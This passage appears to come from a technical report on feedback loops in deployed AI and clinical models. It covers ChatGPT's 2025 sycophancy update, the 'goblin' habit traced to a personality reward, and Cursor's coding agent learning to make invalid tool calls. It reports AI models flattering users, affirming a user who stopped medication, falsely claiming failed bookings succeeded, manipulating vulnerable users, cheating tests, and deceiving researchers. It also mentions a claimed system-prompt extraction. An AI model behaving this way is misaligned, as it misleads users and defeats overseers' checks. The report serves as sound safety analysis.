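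A holdout of randomly chosen patients, treated without alerts, avoids these assumptions. In the worked example, withholding alerts from ten of the 100 patients would lead to about two more deaths a year, and ten patients are too few for a precise estimate. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss randomizing whole units or hospitals instead, but such trials can take years, during which the model may go out of date. Silent deployment, in which the model runs on real patients but staff don't see its output, is a safer source of unaffected data, though only until the hospital switches the alerts on. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends it as a first stage.

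Another approach, prediction under intervention, estimates each patient's risk both with and without treatment. In the worked example, it would give 20% with treatment and 40% without, and the alert would stay on because of the 20-point difference. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach in principle, but it works best with data from randomized trials, which most hospitals lack for most treatments.

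A model that changes during a study is also hard to evaluate, because earlier patients' outcomes affect the predictions for later patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) calculates the risks the model would have predicted for each patient if the patients had arrived in different orders. It then compares patients who qualified for treatment with patients who had similar sets of predicted risks but did not qualify. This measures the effect of qualifying for treatment, which may differ from the effect of receiving it.

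### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that often retrains its model would therefore have to apply repeatedly. A law passed in December 2022 lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

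The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the maker describe each planned change, set out a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The August 2025 version recommends the same three parts. Because both versions are recommendations, a maker can propose another way of meeting the law.

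Models that learn continuously are eligible, because the 2024 text explicitly includes models that software updates automatically as well as those that people update by hand. But a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a model to learn on its own or for a maker to replace the model freely. A plan also governs only the maker's changes to the device. If a hospital moves to a new record system, the device's inputs can change without any action by the maker.

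According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under an authorized plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original on a locked test set, with no patient appearing in both training and test data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

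A similar test could catch the fault in the worked example if the test records came from before the alerts. The retrained model would flag no one in the group, but the test records would show 40% of them dying. If the maker had refreshed the test set with records from the year of the alerts, the model's 20% estimate would look correct. Fibresolve is less exposed to this problem because later treatment can't change whether a patient already had the disease. The FDA's plans rely on advance review of each type of change, while the EU's AI Act has a rule specifically on feedback loops.

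Few devices have such a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right and covered the same kinds of device, only 15 of the 626 devices authorized in 2023 and 2025 would have had a plan, so the two studies probably counted differently.

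## ChatGPT in April 2025: user ratings as a reward signal

A device maker with an authorized FDA plan commits in advance to the tests its retrained model must pass. OpenAI set its own tests for ChatGPT. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well on most of those tests. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them constantly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

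Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case, reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

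OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the week of the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trains and tests its updates. In *2nd May 2025*, the software developer Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of an outage.

### The update and its withdrawal

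OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. To make an update, engineers try many small changes to the training process separately, combine the promising ones in a single model, and evaluate the result. The candidates for the April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

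The training ends with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response on, for example, whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI added the user-rating signal to change what the model learned, so it was not a software change in the sense used here. OpenAI did not intend the effect the signal had in combination with everything else. The model also wasn't learning in production, since the ratings came from people using ChatGPT but the training took place before the release.

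| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the return for free users, with paying users to follow later that day |

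The last detail comes from The Decoder (2025), and the other dates from OpenAI's second account.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software adds to every conversation. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt's wording from before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. The earlier prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, the old wording may have added to the sycophancy, though OpenAI did not name it as a cause in either of its accounts.

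### How a new reward weakens an old one

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the signals' weights or scores, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the effect.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are

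candid = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w

The candid answer leads by 0.4 − 0.7w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. At that point ratings make up only 36% of the total weight. The primary signal has not changed and still scores the candid answer 0.4 higher.

Flattery starts to increase well before the flattering answer's total score overtakes the candid answer's. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, which stops the model from always giving the top-scoring answer. With a standard penalty of strength β, full training multiplies the odds of the candid answer against the flattering one by e^(lead/β), where "lead" is the candid answer's lead in total score. The last column of the table assumes β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training.

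| Weight on ratings | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 95% |

Two changes that pass tests separately can also fail when combined. Suppose the ratings have a weight of 0.4, which reduces the candid answer's lead from 0.40 to 0.12. Another team adds a reward for replies that use what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The flattering answer happens to do this more, so the new reward alone would reduce the lead by 0.16, to 0.24. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. It makes up 23% of answers with the ratings alone, 8% with the memory reward alone and 60% with both.

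Each signal's effect is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores, so engineers can't tell from the weights alone how close they are to this point. If users rated the two answers almost equally, at 0.5 and 0.6, the ratings would need a weight of more than 4 to change the outcome.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. OpenAI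 also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to block releases.

The A/B test compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back every day. But the reward signal had trained the model to win the same kind of approval that the test measured. In the business-plan example, the ratings favour flattery by 0.9 to 0.2 whatever weight they are given, so the more the model flatters, the better its A/B result. Google's stuck feature affected testing in a similar way, because logs containing the error made the retrained model look like an improvement.

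OpenAI says some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI's managers knew of doubts and released the model because the users in the test liked it.

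### Experiments with users' approval

Researchers had warned about this kind of reward months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, the new version talked to more simulated users and collected more ratings.

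In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking and the tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it. The model learned both habits within a few rounds. Kongsilp's 2026 experiments showed a similar weakness in supervised fine-tuning, where customers who couldn't see the result often thanked the model for work that had failed.

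Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only when talking to them. On two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, it scored about the same as before training. A company can therefore test for sycophancy and still miss harm to the users most at risk.

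Adding general safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about success and began talking users out of booking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the same risk to Goldman, saying that training against sycophancy may only teach a model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious".

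This experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to manipulate. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real users would reward the same behaviour.

Meta's experiment with real users, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, comes closest to isolating the effect OpenAI described. The researchers trained three versions of a chat model, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and changing only the weight on a third reward, the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

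| Weight on predicted "Love" | "Love" reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell although its weight had not changed, and the safety score fell too. Users tended not to react warmly when the model refused a request, even if it was right to refuse, so the "Love" reward sometimes penalised proper refusals.

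The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed something unclear. It did this because people often leave a "Love" reaction as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. This version had the lowest helpfulness score of the three, but a company that chose between them on "Love" reactions alone would have released it.

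The researchers found that the added reward made the model's tone more cheerful. This result supports OpenAI's claim that an approval reward can weaken other rewards. It is weaker evidence that such a reward produces the kind of sycophancy seen in April 2025, because the researchers didn't measure whether the model agreed with false or dangerous statements.

### The missing ablation

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each of the changes "may have played a part". Engineers could test this with an ablation, which means retraining the model without one of the changes and measuring how much the sycophancy falls. Comparing all eight versions of the model, with each of the three changes present or absent, would separate the effect of each change from the effects of combining them. OpenAI had already tested its candidate changes individually, so it probably had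 some of these versions and could have run a new sycophancy test on them, but it published no such comparison.

The two accounts also differ on whether using the ratings in training was new. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training and says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. In the second, it says the update introduced a reward signal based on those ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

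OpenAI had used other forms of approval, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. Passages that ziyunli quotes on a blog describe a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked GPT-4o. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

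The sycophancy began before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the late-March version OpenAI went back to, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs-based reward was new in April, it can't explain GG's behaviour. Training on users' choices between pairs of responses might, though nobody has published a test of that either.

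Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion. The teams examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This finding agrees with both of OpenAI's accounts and with the direction of Meta's results, so user approval is the most likely main cause of the flattery. The added reward, the release and the flattery are documented, but it remains unknown how much of the flattery came from thumbs ratings, from memory or from the combination.

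### Promises and later practice

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
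- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI also said in its first account that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", later led to another training accident.

OpenAI's promise of new tests is the easiest to verify. Its documentation for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, lists a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October, OpenAI published results from more new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

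*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a release planned for October 2026 because the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. The reasons did not include sycophancy, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another model that users loved and testers distrusted. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and set out how it would report such incidents in future.

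OpenAI continued to train on users' approval. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gives no details. It also says the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the router trains continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer and when they switch models. The router therefore learns in production, unlike the April update to GPT-4o.

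OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to build models that users liked. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* (Tangermann), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff in December to make "better use of user signals". When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

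## ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality: a style that spread to other models

ChatGPT has an optional personality setting that changes its tone. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the choices, which by November 2025 included Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. Another personality, Nerdy, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. The training for Nerdy seems to have given OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins, even to people who had never chosen that personality.

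OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how the company traced the habit to a reward it had written to teach the model the Nerdy style. The model learned the habit in training runs before release, not in production. OpenAI had changed the training deliberately but did not intend this effect, as with the user-rating reward in the GPT-4o update a year earlier. The result was much less serious this time, because an out-of-place "little goblin" in an answer rarely causes harm.

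### A habit that no metric caught

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

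Most faults in a model show up as a falling test score or a jump in some training metric, and engineers can then look for the change that caused it. The increase in goblin mentions produced no such signal, so somebody had to think of counting the word. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch. A 175% rise would make that 2.75 in 10,000, and a test set of 1,000 answers would probably contain no goblins before or after. Even if one appeared, the answer could still be correct and get full marks.

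With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in one personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response produced about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

Training was not the only possible reason for this gap. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise", and people who choose such a personality may ask about fantasy games more often than others do. But the gap had grown quickly. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

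| Personality | Change | GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 times |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 times |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 times |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 times |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

If these figures describe the rate per response, and responses outside Nerdy followed the default personality, then Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins roughly 3.2 times as often as default ones (78 × 1.64/39.8). That ratio would have risen to 78 within two releases. Unless the prompt or its users changed a great deal in that time, most of the gap came from training.

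### Comparing answers to the same task

In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts each task several times. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same matters because fantasy stories are more likely to mention goblins than answers about tax law are, and they may also score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to goblins.

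The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If creature words had no effect on the reward, they would score higher in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

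A small preference for a rare habit can make it many times more common. Under the formula from the GPT-4o example, e^(lead/β) with β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.1 higher because it mentions a goblin becomes 2.7 times as common, and one that scores 0.37 higher becomes about 40 times as common.

The comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and that playfulness may have raised it instead. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "bug" and scoring the same answers again, but it reports no such test. The distinction hardly matters for the model's behaviour, because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the parts that didn't raise the score.

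### How the goblins got out

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. It tracked how often they were mentioned during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if mentions per 10,000 samples rose from 10 to 40 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 to about 4 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because all the personalities use the same weights, so an update that makes a metaphor more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under the others.

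The habit could also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a high-scoring answer that mentions a goblin is reused, the next model learns to imitate it and then writes more such answers itself. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were relevant. Unlike the learning loops in search or advertising, this cycle can pass data from one model to the next without involving any users.

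OpenAI measured the parallel growth but inferred its cause. Another reward for a lively style could have caused both increases. The growth in released models was also far from parallel, at 40 times for Nerdy and 1.6 times for the default. Perhaps later stages of training suppressed the habit in the default personality, but OpenAI doesn't say. It also doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from direct transfer and how much from reused answers. Four training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the Nerdy reward and the reused answers, would separate the two, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

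In an outside experiment modelled on the incident, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. When the training used a persona prompt, the models later mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.4% under other prompts. One of the personas was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt in that case too.

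The habit spread much more when the model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. After that first stage alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. A second stage of training under a persona prompt raised the figure to 68.0%, although the same training had hardly spread the habit in a fresh model. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, reused answers may teach the habit in general, and further Nerdy training may then strengthen it everywhere.

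This was supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues separately used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks with a loophole that let it pass by writing its own fake test. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under the other prompts. But the training prompt only described an expert programmer, which is much closer to a chatbot's normal role than an unapologetically nerdy mentor. The experiments therefore make both routes credible but don't show which mattered more at OpenAI.

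### Why removing the personality was not enough

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. The retirement alone would have reduced total mentions by about 66% if former Nerdy users then saw goblins as often as everyone else.

But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded. One likely reason is the creature words in its fine-tuning data. Its training may also have included the Nerdy reward, since OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it removed that reward. Either way, removing the Nerdy setting from the product could not undo what GPT-5.5 had already learned.

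OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. As a workaround, the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*.

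An instruction like this doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the model to mention goblins again. Instructions can also fail. In the coding experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model cheated in 53.6% of answers even though the prompt explicitly told it not to.

Before OpenAI explained the cause, outsiders tried to find the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of five GPT models with ten answers per question. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time they were asked, without a system prompt, for a creature beginning with G. Neither mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The test was too small to show much, though the writer took it as evidence against a training cause. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, a set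 of ten will not include it about 90% of the time, and a one-word reply leaves no room for a metaphor. The post also reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare models, had found the creature words in its own traffic, which is better evidence that the habit existed outside OpenAI's charts.

### Filtering the words out

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. The filter should keep models from directly copying mentions of goblins. But research on subliminal learning suggests that a trait can sometimes survive such a filter, because text written by a model can transmit the model's preferences without mentioning them.

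In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of a small model. They trained the first model to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every output that contained a word. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and repeated this with each new copy. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer, its immediate successor in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model, which had no owl training, never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation, which would halve it in six to seven generations.

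The tenth-generation models also stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the usual system prompt, although their internal activity was still measurably shifted towards that of the owl-loving models. A company that tested them only without that prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

Models can also pick up a preference from ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained models on paraphrases written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. The trained models' preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can transfer too. In tests with 30 favourite colours, student models often picked up a colour related to their teacher model's favourite.

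There are good reasons to doubt that this happened with the goblins. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical. They also used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on this method, and in its experiments the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. GPT-5.5's data also contained many explicit mentions of goblins, which could explain what it learned without a hidden signal.

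Training on reused answers may also be better at preserving a habit than at increasing it. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly faded or stayed constant, and in the rare cases when they grew, the writing usually became less coherent. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth disappeared if they restarted from the original model each time. OpenAI says a model's answers may also be reused in preference data. On this evidence, fine-tuning on old answers could have passed the goblin habit on to GPT-5.5, but the increase over GPT-5.4 probably also required a reward or preference training.

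A company can also try to stop a style from spreading while it trains the model. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the model answers when the persona prompt is absent:

total loss = loss on the new style + D(original model without the prompt, new model without the prompt)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for each possible answer have moved from the original's. The researchers tested the penalty on the hardest case, goblin training under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where the habit normally spreads widely. In one model, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning reduced cheating in the coding experiment to at most 0.2% and kept most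 of the improvement in correct answers. The method needs no list of forbidden words, so it could have limited goblin mentions before anyone noticed them.

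## Cursor's coding agent: a filter rule that taught it to make invalid tool calls

ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins both came from OpenAI's training before release. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, also trains its models after release, on the reactions of the programmers who use them. As a result, its coding agent, Composer, can change several times a day. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, Cursor described this process in March 2026, along with two bad habits that Composer learned because of how Cursor's software turned users' reactions into rewards.

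### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first used the method on Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever somebody types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions are distracting, so a model like this should sometimes show nothing. According to Jackson and colleagues' post on Tab, GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions. Under the simplified reward described earlier, a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

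Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and wait for users to react to it. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the whole reduction came from suggestions that users rejected. Jackson and colleagues compare only the old and new models, so other differences between them may explain some of the gain.

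The one-in-four threshold holds only if the editor records acceptances correctly. Suppose an update made the editor log 10% of acceptances as rejections. The average reward for a suggestion with a true acceptance chance of p would then be 0.9p − 0.25 instead of p − 0.25, and the threshold would rise from 25% to about 28%. Tab would stop making some useful suggestions, even though its reward formula and users had not changed.

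### A new version every five hours

Composer uses tool calls to read and edit files, search the codebase and run commands. Tool calls are structured requests that the surrounding software, called the harness, carries out. The harness also supplies the model's prompt.

Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle for Composer that takes about five hours. Code in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and data pipelines on Cursor's servers turn these records into reward signals. Each round uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from conversations with the current checkpoint. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the company's own engineering work. If the results show no significant decline, Cursor releases the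 checkpoint and the next round begins.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, group sizes or uncertainty. If these are relative changes and 10% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied message, the share would have fallen to about 9.7%. That gain is small, but the loop can run more than four times a day, so many such gains could add up.

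Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulation, on copies of real coding environments. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says this is partly because the model can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts gives a precise signal. A real user's request produces only one attempt, and a failed attempt wastes the user's time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that a model has to be good before it can learn from users, because people don't use a bad one and so give it no feedback.

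### The discarded tool calls

A tool call is invalid if, for example, it names a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out a required argument. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues don't explain why, but the rule looks like routine data cleaning, since a malformed command seems to be weak evidence of the quality of the code. As far as their account shows, the rule was there from the start, so the fault came from existing software and not from an edit to it.

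Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. If the chance of success is p, a valid attempt earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An invalid call scores zero because the example never reaches training. A valid attempt with probability p of success has an expected score of 2p − 1. When p is below one half, that score is negative, so an invalid call does better. With a 20% chance of success, for example, a valid attempt has an expected score of −0.6.

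The model can learn to make invalid calls even though training never includes them and so never rewards them. Its probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training makes failed valid attempts less likely, everything else the model might have done becomes more likely, including the invalid call.

A model with only two actions shows how this works. Let v be the probability of a valid attempt and 1 − v the probability of an invalid call. The softmax, the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives

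v = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where z is the score of the valid attempt minus the score of the invalid call. After a valid attempt, a policy gradient method changes z by the step size times the reward times (1 − v). Suppose v is 90% and the step size is 1. A failed attempt lowers z by 0.1, and the probability of an invalid call rises from 10% to 10.9%. A success lowers it to 9.1%. On a task with a 20% chance of success, there are four failures for every success, so invalid calls become steadily more common.

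Averaged over all outcomes, the change in z at each update is

v(1 − v)(2p − 1)

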